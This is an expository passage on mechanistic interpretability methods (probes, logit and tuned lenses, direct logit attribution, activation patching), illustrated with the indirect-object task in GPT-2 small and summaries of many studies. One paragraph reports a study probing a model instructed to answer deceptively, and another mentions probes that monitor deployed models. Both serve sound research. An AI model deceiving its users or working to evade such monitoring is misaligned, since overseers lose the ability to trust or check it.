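The published AUC for feature 17,491 alone is 0.839. The feature predicted failure almost exactly as well as checking for one word.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three controls, and none clearly supported the proposed mechanism. They first subtracted the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts. Accuracy should have risen if the feature caused the failures, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Removing this feature alone therefore doesn't repair the model. Information about "keys" could still be harmful, because the nine next-strongest features, with *d* values between 2.66 and 2.90,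 stayed in place. The damage could also have occurred in an earlier layer.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also predicted failure from the raw hidden state, without the SAE. The AUC was 0.929, against 0.927 for the 100 strongest SAE features and 0.933 for all 24,576. The SAE's features had labels that people can read, but they added no predictive power. The comparison may favour the 100 features, since they seem to have been selected using all 300 prompts, including those later used to test the classifier. "Keys" prompts also appeared in both the training and test sets, so these scores largely measure how well a classifier can recognise one word. Without those prompts, only five features differed significantly, though only 19 failures remained, which made differences harder to detect.

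The third control used new prompts generated with other random seeds. Across the five sets, the failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one set. The features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in the original analysis. The top features were nearly tied, and their order changed with the prompts. This undermines a claim that one feature is special, but not the finding that the word "keys" matters.

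First-word scoring doesn't separate wrong names from other words, so many of the failures may not have been wrong names. If so, the hidden state mostly predicted whether the next word would be a name, and the model may still have ranked Mary and John correctly. The sign of *D* on the 45 prompts would show whether it did. Without that information, even perfect prediction of failure from layer 8 would not be evidence about the decision that IOI is supposed to test.

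### When decodability and use part

Other researchers have compared what probes find with what the model needs in settings where they know the correct computation or can edit the features directly. The bracket-sequence models in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* needed one attention link but could do without the probed depth and distance directions in the residual stream. In the harder versions of the task, blocking that link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. However, further interventions inside the attention head showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where it attends, so the model does make some use of them.

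Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used arithmetic to ask a more specific question: does information travel along the route that the probes suggest? They trained transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The requested position is *D*, which here has nothing to do with the logit difference:

digit = ⌊*N* / *B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*

For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the answer is 15. One way to compute it from the formula is to calculate *B*^*D*, divide *N* by the result, round down and take the remainder. Across three training runs, the models answered 99.83% of new combinations correctly, and linear probes found the intermediate values where a model using this procedure might store them. At the token for *D*, a probe explained all the variation in *B*^*D* and 96% of the variation in the quotient *N*/*B*^*D*.

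Darade and Thorat included two of the baselines. A linear model given the raw values of *N*, *B* and *D* explained only 25% of the variation in *B*^*D* and 50% in the quotient, so a linear relation with the inputs does not fully explain the probes' scores. Probes on untrained networks did much better than the linear model, in some cases nearly as well as probes on trained networks. Training made the quotient easier to decode, but at the token for *D* it closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

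They then replaced what the answer positions received from the *D* token with what those positions received from it in another problem. If that route carried the quotient, changing *N* or *B* in the other problem should have changed the answer, but the models gave the original answer 100% of the time. When only *D* differed, they gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was decodable at the *D* token, but the route from that token to the answer carried only the digit position. The experiment doesn't rule out that the models use the quotient elsewhere, although a wider search found mostly separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D* that met near the output.

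Probes can also point to something causal while giving a misleading picture of its parts. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a larger model, under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took a direction that separates true from false statements and divided it into SAE features. If feature *i* has activation *f*ᵢ and direction *d*ᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

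*w* · *h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ (*w* · *d*ᵢ)

To find the important features, we can rank them by the size of *w* · *d*ᵢ, their alignment with the probe, or by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits is to each feature. The two top-16 lists had only two features in common. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed the model's answer on 6.1% of statements, compared with 0.8% for 16 random features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 12.1%.

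According to the formula, a feature that points in the same direction as the probe contributes almost nothing if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both alignment and activation, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 18.1% when the entire probe direction was removed. So the title of their study is right as a general warning, but this probe had found a causal direction. Most of the changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more honest.

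Negative results need as much care as positive ones, because a model's behaviour can survive a deletion if the state holds a second copy of the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a state contains the same value twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). The old probe then fails, but a new probe and the model can both still read the second copy. In nearly all of Jiang's small sequence models, a new probe recovered the original accuracy after the deletion.

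Jiang therefore removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat guessing or the deletions reached a fixed limit. One task was parity, which requires tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. In a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned for this task, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points on average. Deleting 256 directions found by successive probes removed 71% of the model's above-chance accuracy, while deleting 256 random directions removed 2.4%. The model therefore relied on information that had looked unused when only one direction was deleted. The results varied widely between training runs. Some information usually remained in the pretrained models, so the true dependence may be greater. In one clear counterexample, a run of a small model of another type, Mamba, a new probe performed at chance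 after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task.

The same problem affects the ablation of feature 17,491. If a new probe can still detect "keys" in the edited states, the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about whether GPT-2 small uses that information.

### What a probe still establishes

Probes are still useful. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe probing as a measure of availability, which is a real property of a hidden state. If a probe for the first- or second-named person passes the relevant baselines on new templates, a simple readout can recover the answer at that layer, and that is enough for some purposes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several kinds of probe for classifying a deployed model's activations. A monitor of this kind has to predict reliably, even if the model doesn't use the same information. It still needs the text baseline,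 because a failure monitor trained on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts would mostly detect the word "keys".

Probes can also suggest where to intervene. Tiwari and colleagues found their most effective small set of features by starting from a probe, and intervening on those features provided the causal evidence. But the layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where intervening affects the model most. In Pythia-160M fine-tuned to track bracket depth, Jiang's probe was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points on average.

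## Projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary

A probe needs labelled examples, and its result depends on how the researcher trained it. The matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into logits can serve as a readout without further training. The hidden state after a middle layer has 768 numbers, as the last one does, so a researcher can apply the same matrix to it and see which words score highest.

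### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, *interpreting GPT*. For the state at "to" after layer *l*, it works as follows:

1. Record the hidden state, *h*ₗ.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, LayerNorm (LN). It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.
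3. Multiply the result by the output matrix, *W*.
4. Compare the scores, or turn them into probabilities with the softmax.

In symbols:

*z*ₗ = *W* · LN(*h*ₗ)

The real logits come from almost the same formula:

*z* = *W* · LN(*h*ₗ + outputs of all later layers)

The logit lens gives the logits the model would produce at a given position if every later layer added nothing to the hidden state. After the last layer, it gives the model's actual logits.

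In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the top words usually went from nonsense or rough guesses to something close to the final prediction, often long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top continuation was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". The architecture doesn't guarantee such readable results. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could rotate the state before working on it, and the model could still compute the same outputs even though the logit lens would return gibberish.

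The logit lens is therefore a probe with a fixed direction. To compare Mary with John, it uses the same Mary-minus-John direction that gives *D* after the last layer, so it can't memorise labels as a trained probe can. The lens is applied to a hidden state, but its scores measure only how far that state already resembles a next-token prediction. It also leaves the run unchanged, so the scores can't show that the model uses what the lens displays.

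### When Mary first leads at layer 9

In a hypothetical run of GPT-2 small on the prompt about Mary and John, with layers counted from zero, the lens's logit difference at layer ℓ is *D*ₗ = *r*/σ. Here *r* is the dot product of the centred hidden state with the Mary-minus-John direction, and σ is the state's standard deviation. This formula folds LayerNorm's learned scale into the output matrix and ignores its learned shift.

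| State at "to" after layer | *r* | σ | *D*ₗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −6 | 12 | −0.5 |
| 8 | −9 | 15 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 12 | 20 | +0.6 |
| 10 | 60 | 24 | +2.5 |
| 11 | 105 | 30 | +3.5 |

Mary first leads after layer 9. That permits two statements:

- This state already favours Mary over John under the logit lens.
- If layers 10 and 11 added nothing at "to", the model would still prefer Mary to John on this prompt.

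It doesn't permit these:

- The model decided at layer 9.
- The states before layer 9 held no information about the answer.
- Layers 10 and 11 could only have confirmed the choice.

If Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit is right, the state after layer 8 already contains the position of the name to avoid. That could be enough to determine the choice, even though the lens still gives John a slightly higher score at that point. Layer 9 would then be where the answer is first represented as a word.

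The top-ranked token at an intermediate layer may also not be final, because later layers can change the ranking. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. On stories with ten links, the logit lens ranked the right answer first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning. At the final layer, accuracy was 10%, and the top token was often a blank line of underscores. They suspect that the prompt format was partly responsible, since the model had been trained on a different one.

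The crossing point also depends on whether we include the average contribution of later layers. Suppose the layers after layer 8 add 10 to *r* on average, whatever the prompt. Including that constant raises *r* after layer 8 to +1, so Mary already leads there. Comparing the prompt with its twin, in which John is the right answer, helps to expose such an offset, because the offset favours Mary in both prompts.

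*An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 on questions about several documents. It recorded the layer where the correct token first ranked highest and the layer from which it stayed highest. The gap between these layers tended to be widest when the relevant document was in the middle. Kongmanee concludes that this highlights which layers are essential for determining the output, but lens readings alone can't support that conclusion. They show where the correct token becomes readable from the hidden states, and the study didn't change any layer to test its effect on the output. Kongmanee also acknowledges that middle layers may do work that token predictions don't capture.

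### The tuned lens

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but poorly on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) documented the failures in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In OPT-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, the lens's top token was often the input word in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, and its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers.

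Their remedy was to translate each state before reading it:

*z*ₗ = *W* · LN(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

The vector *b*ₗ corrects for what later layers add on average, and the matrix *A*ₗ corrects for differences in how layers represent the same information. Belrose and colleagues trained both to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution, without changing the model. The trajectories in Fedzechkina and colleagues' comparison came from this kind of lens.

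A better projection from hidden states to the vocabulary can greatly change the layer at which a model appears to settle on its output. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examined how a model gets from "best" to "worst". For the same computation, the relevant machinery appeared only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but six layers earlier with the tuned lens.

A tuned lens can show an answer at an earlier layer than the one where the model computes it, because the lens is trained to match the final output and can learn to do some of the later layers' computation. If a state encodes "France" and the model retrieves "Paris" three layers later, the lens could learn to turn "France" into "Paris" itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that the tuned lens decodes more accurately but is a less faithful guide to when the model has finished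 computing. Curth and colleagues similarly chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state was to a readable answer without further processing.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's predictions at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, then removed each one from the model's own hidden states. Directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens picks out directions that matter to the model, but it doesn't show that the model had reached its answer by layer 18.

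### Dividing the logit difference among components

Direct logit attribution applies the output matrix to the separate pieces of the final state. Because that state is a sum, its dot product with the Mary-minus-John direction is a sum too. If *o*꜀ is the centred output of component *c* and *d* is that direction, then

direct contribution of *c* = (*o*꜀ · *d*) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the *final* state. In the invented run, σ is 30. Everything up to layer 8 contributes −9/30 = −0.3, layer 9 contributes 21/30 = +0.7, layer 10 contributes +1.6 and layer 11 contributes +1.5. The total is 3.5, the final logit difference. So the layer where Mary first leads supplies only a fifth of the final difference.

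These contributions add up exactly, but they measure only each component's direct effect on the output. The heads in layers 7 and 8 of the IOI circuit influence the later name movers, and the method attributes the resulting change to the name movers alone. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found that some late heads in a Gemma model had a direct contribution of zero, yet removing them changed the model's preference between plus and minus because they acted through later MLPs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses direct contributions to rank heads but doesn't assume that they add up to the effect of intervening on those heads.

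The method can also attribute an effect to a component that has none. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model built like GPT-2. Six heads in layer 2 typically removed about 91% of what one head in layer 0 had written. That early head still appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution barely changed, so it can't have been responding to the sentence. The later heads' erasure appeared as separate negative contributions, so looking only at the early head would have missed the cancellation.

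### Information that is not yet a word

A lens converts a hidden state into a prediction of the next token, but the hidden state also supplies information to later positions. That information may not correspond to any word, as with a pointer to the second-named person, or it may correspond to a word that doesn't come next. For example, in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the hidden state at "Dallas" can encode "Texas" without predicting it, because the next word is "is".

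Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested this case in *MicroLens*, using Gemma-3-4B-it, a model with 4 billion parameters and 34 layers. They compared the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The J-lens multiplies the state by a matrix *J*ₗ before the usual readout:

*z*ₗ = *W* · LN(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ)

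*J*ₗ describes how, on average over many texts, a small change to the state at layer *l* affects the final states at the same and later positions. Unlike the tuned lens, it isn't trained to match the model's next-token prediction.

At the city token, the J-lens typically showed the state (here, Texas) among its top five words from layer 7, and the logit lens from layer 22. For similar questions about cities and countries around the world, the layers were 15 for the J-lens and 24 for the logit lens. As a control, Zahedi and colleagues looked for a wrong US state at the city token, and it never reached either lens's top five.

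They then edited the hidden state. They removed its component along the J-lens direction for "Texas" and added four times that amount along the direction for "California". If the model used "Texas" to find the capital, it should now answer "Sacramento". The results below use only questions that the model had answered correctly:

| Place of the swap | US states: new capital given | World countries: new capital given |
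|---|---|---|
| City token, best layer | 92% (layer 21) | 98% (layer 18) |
| Last token, best layer | 8% | 22% |

Random edits never succeeded. The swaps at the city token worked one layer before the logit lens typically showed the US state and six layers before it showed the country. The model was therefore using information that the logit lens did not yet show, so failing to find it with the lens at those layers would have been poor evidence that it was absent.

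At the last token, by contrast, the J-lens showed "Texas" from about layer 23, but swapping it for another state rarely produced the new capital. On the Dallas question, the model answered with the new state, "California", instead of its capital. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of the state at the city token, not the one at the last token.

The successful swaps are stronger evidence than the failed ones. In the same study, swaps of this kind gave the right new answer at most 7% of the time for antonyms and translations, while copying the whole hidden state succeeded 80% to 88% of the time. The hidden state contained the word, but the J-lens direction didn't capture it. That explanation is less likely at the last token, where the J-lens did show "Texas", but a failed edit along one direction doesn't rule out that the model uses the information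 in another form.

### Changes the output matrix barely registers

A hidden state can also change in directions that have almost no direct effect on any logit. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small uses such directions. They measured how strongly the output matrix responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions, and the response was almost zero for about a dozen of them. Six neurons in the last layer's MLP had unusually large weights and wrote almost entirely in these directions.

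These "entropy neurons" work through the final normalisation. They add a large vector in a nearly invisible direction, which leaves *r* about the same but raises σ, shrinking every logit difference. In the invented run, raising σ from 30 to 42 would lower *D* from 3.5 to 2.5. Mary would still be more likely than John, but the odds would fall from about 33 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction error, then repeated the measurement with σ held fixed. Holding σ fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and for some it removed all but a small fraction. Direct logit attribution also holds σ fixed, so it would make these neurons look nearly irrelevant. The logit lens recalculates σ for each state,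 so it would show the loss of confidence, but not a shift toward any particular word.

Entropy neurons seldom change which token ranks first, so they matter more for claims about confidence than for claims about the choice between Mary and John. A much larger limitation for claims about that choice is that *r* depends on a single direction. A middle-layer state can change in any perpendicular direction without changing *r*, and that change may still cause a later head or MLP to reverse the answer.

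Hidden states that look increasingly alike can also produce large differences in the output. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) ran GPT-2 small on pairs of sentences that used a word such as "bank" in different senses. The average cosine distance between the word's two hidden states rose from 0.069 in the early layers to 0.215 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.167 in the late layers. The divergence between the two logit-lens predictions kept growing, from 2.08 to 10.70 to 16.45. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose final predictions differed, which made some late divergence inevitable but did not guarantee the fall in distance. A researcher who measured only distance could have concluded that the model was losing the distinction between the word's senses when that distinction was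 affecting the predictions most.

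## Replacing the state of one layer

Activation patching changes the model's run, whereas probes and lenses do not. A researcher copies a hidden state from the run on one prompt into the run on another, computes the remaining layers, and checks whether the answer changes. If the model now gives John a higher probability than Mary, the copied state was enough to change the answer in that run. However, the architecture guarantees some of these changes, so they are not evidence of where the model determines its answer.

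### The procedure

The donor run supplies the state and the base run receives it. Take the sentence about Mary and John as the base and its twin, in which Mary is the giver, as the donor. A patch after layer 8 works like this:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt and save the hidden state at "to" after layer 8.
2. Run the model on the base prompt up to the end of layer 8.
3. Overwrite the state at "to" with the saved one, leaving every other position alone.
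4. Let layers 9 to 11 run as usual and record the logits.
5. Repeat this for other layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Researchers usually report a normalised effect, which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it moves the logit difference all the way to the donor's value:

*E* = (*D* patched − *D* base) / (*D* donor − *D* base)

Suppose *D* is 3.5 on the base prompt, −3.5 on the donor prompt and 1.4 after patching. Then *E* = (1.4 − 3.5) / (−3.5 − 3.5) = 0.3. The model still prefers Mary, because with these numbers *D* changes sign only when *E* passes 0.5. *E* can also fall below 0 or exceed 1, and it becomes unstable when the two runs have nearly the same *D*. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) patched nine Qwen3 models on choices between a reward soon and a larger one later. They warn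 that this instability makes the smallest models' scores unreliable.

Patching can run in two directions. Suppose a damaged prompt contains three unrelated names and gives the model no reason to choose Mary. *Restoring* copies a state from the intact run into the damaged one and tests whether that state is sufficient to make the model choose Mary again. *Corrupting* copies a state from the damaged run into the intact one and tests whether the original state was necessary for that choice. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. In the pair about Mary and John, both prompts are intact and have a right answer, so either can serve as the damaged one. Patching both ways is still worthwhile because the effects may differ.

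### Two results known in advance

Let *H*ₗ stand for the hidden states at all positions after layer *l*, and *F*ₗ for everything the model does afterwards. The later layers have no other source of information about the prompt, so

logits = *F*ₗ(*H*ₗ)

If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, a researcher can replace every state in *H*ₗ with the donor's. The model then applies *F*ₗ to the donor's states and produces exactly the donor's output. Because this happens at every layer, it doesn't show that the output is determined at the layer where the states were replaced. Replacing the states before the first layer, for example, is equivalent to entering the donor prompt.

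After the final layer, the next-token logits depend only on the state at the last position. Copying the donor's final state at "to" therefore reproduces the donor's logits whatever the task and however the model solves it, and would do so even in a network with random weights.

These two facts also fix the ends of most patching curves. The sentence about Mary and John differs from its twin in one word, the giver's name, so four of the values below follow from the architecture without an experiment, as do both values for all positions together:

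| State replaced | Effect before the first layer | Effect after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| At the giver's name | 1 | 0 |
| At "to" | 0 | 1 |
| At all positions | 1 | 1 |

Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the giver's name, so replacing that state turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, the state at the giver's name no longer affects the prediction at "to". The effect must therefore move from one position to the other in between, and experiments are needed only to find where and how abruptly this happens.

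Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the hidden state only at the last token before the model's choice, because patching all positions would have been uninformative. In every model, the effect passed 0.5 at around 65% to 70% of the depth and reached 1.0 by 80%. An effect of 1.0 was expected, but the discovery is that it occurred at nearly the same relative depth in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with the caveat about the smallest models.

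The guaranteed results are good checks on the code. If patching every position doesn't return the donor's logits, the code has a mistake.

### A test with three outcomes

A patch from the twin sentence has a serious weakness. If the model switches to John, the copied state may have contained the name "John", or it may have contained an instruction such as "choose the second name". Both give the same answer, because John is the second name in both prompts. Using different names in the donor separates them:

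- *Base:* "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- *Donor:* "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to" (answer: Tom)

Copy the donor's state at "to" into the base run after some layer, and see which name gets the highest logit:

- *Mary:* the replacement had no effect on the choice.
- *Tom:* the state carried the answer token itself.
- *John:* the state carried something more abstract, "choose the second name", and later layers applied it to the names in the base prompt.

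Of these results, "John" is the strongest evidence about the representation. Patching after the last layer always produces "Tom", so getting "Tom" at a late layer may show little more than that the output is nearly finished. The model would have output "Mary" without the patch. "John" is not the correct answer to either prompt, so copying the donor's finished output could not produce it. To output "John", the model needs a relation from one run and a name from the other, so the layers after the patch must still use the copied state to select among the names.

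The earlier account of the IOI circuit predicts all three outcomes. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from one position, so a patch before layer 7 should leave Mary as the answer. After layer 8, the copied state should steer the name movers away from Mary, whose name is in the same position as Anna's. Wang and colleagues' fitted sum suggests a size for this effect. The position signal is inverted and the name signal comes from an unrelated person, so *D* ≈ 2.31 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0 = −2.31, or odds of about 10 to 1 for John over Mary. This is only a prediction, since they fitted the sum to edits of the S-inhibition heads and not of the whole state. After layer 9, the outcome could be mixed, because two name movers would already have copied "Tom" while the one in layer 10 would still attend to names in the base prompt. After layer 11, the answer has to be Tom.

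The choice of donor decides which possibilities the test can separate. Heimersheim and Nanda list alternative IOI prompts by the property that each one changes, and the same reasoning gives these predictions for the base above:

| Donor prompt | Donor's answer | Result if the state carries the name | Result if the state carries its place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | John | John |
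| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | John | Mary |
| Anna and Tom … Anna gave | Tom | Tom | John |
| Anna and Tom … Tom gave | Anna | Anna | Mary |

The last row also provides a control. John is the wrong answer to the base prompt, so a patch that damages the mechanism might also raise the logit for John, but it should do so whether the giver in the donor prompt is Anna or Tom. If John has the higher logit only when the giver is Anna, damage is a poor explanation for the result.

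The logits of all the names need to be recorded. Recording only Mary's logit minus John's would miss a switch to Tom, and recording only Mary's minus Tom's would miss a switch to John, the most interesting outcome. Even if John clearly had the highest logit, the exact instruction would remain uncertain, because "choose the second name", "avoid the first name" and "copy the fourth word" all fit these prompts. Adding a few words before the names in one of the two prompts would test "copy the fourth word", and adding a third name would help to distinguish the other two instructions.

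### Reading a curve across layers

Repeating a patch at every layer gives a curve of its effect for each position. A jump in the curve for the last position is more direct evidence of the layer at which information reaches that position than of the layer at which the model's answer is determined.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, published an unusually clear pair of curves. Their model, Laya, is not a GPT. It is a 28-layer encoder, in which tokens can attend in both directions, and it answers a question by scoring a list of options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token in front, and the model computes the option's score at the marker. Khan and colleagues moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, which cut the accuracy of their fine-tuned version from 90.3% to 26.6% on 320 questions. They then copied states from the run with the original names into the run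 with the misplaced ones and measured how much of the right option's lead returned. On the two kinds of question that they also used to select components, the restored fractions were:

| States restored | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

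Restoring the state at the names recovers most of the answer up to layer 15, but has no effect by layer 24 because the necessary information has already reached the markers. Restoring the state at the markers shows the reverse pattern, with the largest jump at layer 16. Two other kinds of question gave similar curves, although the markers' value at layer 16 was lower, at 0.70.

A different intervention points to the same layers. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, the share of answers that followed the misplaced name fell from 66.9% to 16.2%. Blocking it in layer 16 alone lowered that share by 41.2 percentage points, more than blocking it in any other single layer did. So the curves track the movement of information, and from the blocking experiment the researchers also know which attention links moved it.

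At layer 16, restoring the names gives 0.56 and restoring the markers gives 0.90. These restored fractions add up to 1.46, so they aren't shares of a total. During the transfer, restoring either set of states alone can recover much of the answer, and a single crossing point would not show this overlap.

GPT-2 small shows a related pattern on IOI. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that, in patching across all 12 layers and 15 token positions, the correct name's position had a positive effect throughout the network, while the last position became the active site for the prediction by layers 10 and 11. That fits the name movers in layers 9 and 10. But a late rise at the last position, "to", doesn't rule out an earlier pointer. If the two prompts contain different names in the same order, they share the same pointer, so copying it from one run to the other can't change anything.

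Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, found the same exchange between input and output positions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts asked for sums such as two months from March. They added differences between average states rather than replacing whole states. For an input-side edit, they subtracted the average state at the word "January" from the average at "February" and added the difference at the month token. For an output-side edit, they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted and added the difference between two groups' average states at the last token. They measured how far each edit moved the logits towards the new answer.

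Input-side edits worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and output-side edits worked in the last third. Editing the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same result, as did similar tasks about weekdays and hours. By one estimation method, the depth of the crossover between the two kinds of edit varied within each model by no more than 2.5% of the layers across the three tasks.

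Haim and McNamee conclude that the models switch sharply from processing the context to forming the prediction. The architecture largely fixes the ends of these curves, as it does for whole-state patches, so the findings are the sharpness of the switch and its stable depth. These don't show that the models determine the month at that depth, since a pointer or a partial result could reach the last token before the predicted month does.

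### Donor controls in a board game

A patch replaces a state with one from another prompt, and the mismatch alone might disturb the model. Researchers therefore need to show that the content of the new state, not the mismatch, causes the effect. Nagar and Tan (2026) tried to show this in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* with a small language model they had trained to play noughts and crosses.

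Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards, each made up of a base board and a donor board. The two boards differed only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces, and each had a single best move that was wrong for the other. Without patching, the model played the base board's best move in 72 cases and the donor board's in 10. When they replaced the state at the answer position after layer 25 of 28 with the state from the donor board, the model played the donor board's best move in 66 cases. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged.

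If the model plays the donor boards as well as the base boards, even a perfect transfer would produce only about 72 of these moves. A result of 66 is therefore close to the maximum, as expected three layers from the end. The comparison with earlier layers is more informative because it shows that the change at the answer position happens between layers 21 and 25. Nagar and Tan go further and say that the intervention locates the decision in the late layers, but the earlier layers could have worked out the move at other positions, where this experiment didn't intervene.

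Their other control used a donor board unrelated to the base, and the count was 12 of 100, far below 66, so the effect depends on the donor. It is less clear what the 12 cases are. The main text describes them as cases in which the prediction changed, and the appendix as cases in which the unrelated board's move transferred. If the state at layer 25 contains a finished move, an unrelated board's state should transfer its move about as often as a paired board's does, so both descriptions are puzzling. Perhaps the state contains something that affects the prediction only when the rest of the board nearly matches. Or perhaps the count refers to the *paired* board's best move, in which case 12 is close to the unpatched rate of 10.

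For IOI, an unrelated donor about Anna and Tom should produce Tom if the state carries the answer token, but John if it carries a name's place in the order. A control that only checks whether the original switch disappears would treat both results as failures.

### Causal tracing and its critics

Much of the present practice grew out of work on factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of patching called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer member of the family. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they compared three runs:

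- a clean run, in which the model predicts "Seattle"
- a corrupted run, with random noise added to the word vectors for "The Space Needle"
- a restored run, with the same noise but with one hidden state copied back from the clean run

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state after layer 15 at the subject's last token, here the end of "Needle", brought back 8.7 points. States at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in late layers, which Meng and colleagues rightly called "unsurprising". The new finding was the earlier effect at the subject's last token. When they restored only the MLP contribution there, the effect reached 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies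 them to the end of the prompt.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed how much such a map depends on the method. When they replaced the subject with another one (for example, "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum"), the clear peak around layer 16 in GPT-2 XL almost vanished. Adding noise to the subject instead gave peaks two to five times as high. With replaced subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The MLP results of Meng and colleagues came from restoring several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as adding up the effects of single layers, and that the single-layer peak was weak.

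Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states that never occur on ordinary text, and they found some evidence for this in the IOI task. On clean prompts, the name movers direct 58% of their attention to the right name. When the names' roles are swapped, the heads behave the same way and attend to the new right answer. After noise, they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, whereas the same repair worked fully after a swap. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the noise results as illusory, and they report that on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave sharper peaks than noise did.

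Even the choice of which word to change affected the map. Changing the second "John" caused most of the methods to miss well-established name movers. When the first "John" and "Mary" were changed instead, almost every method found all three. The two changes trace different information, so neither map is simply the correct one.

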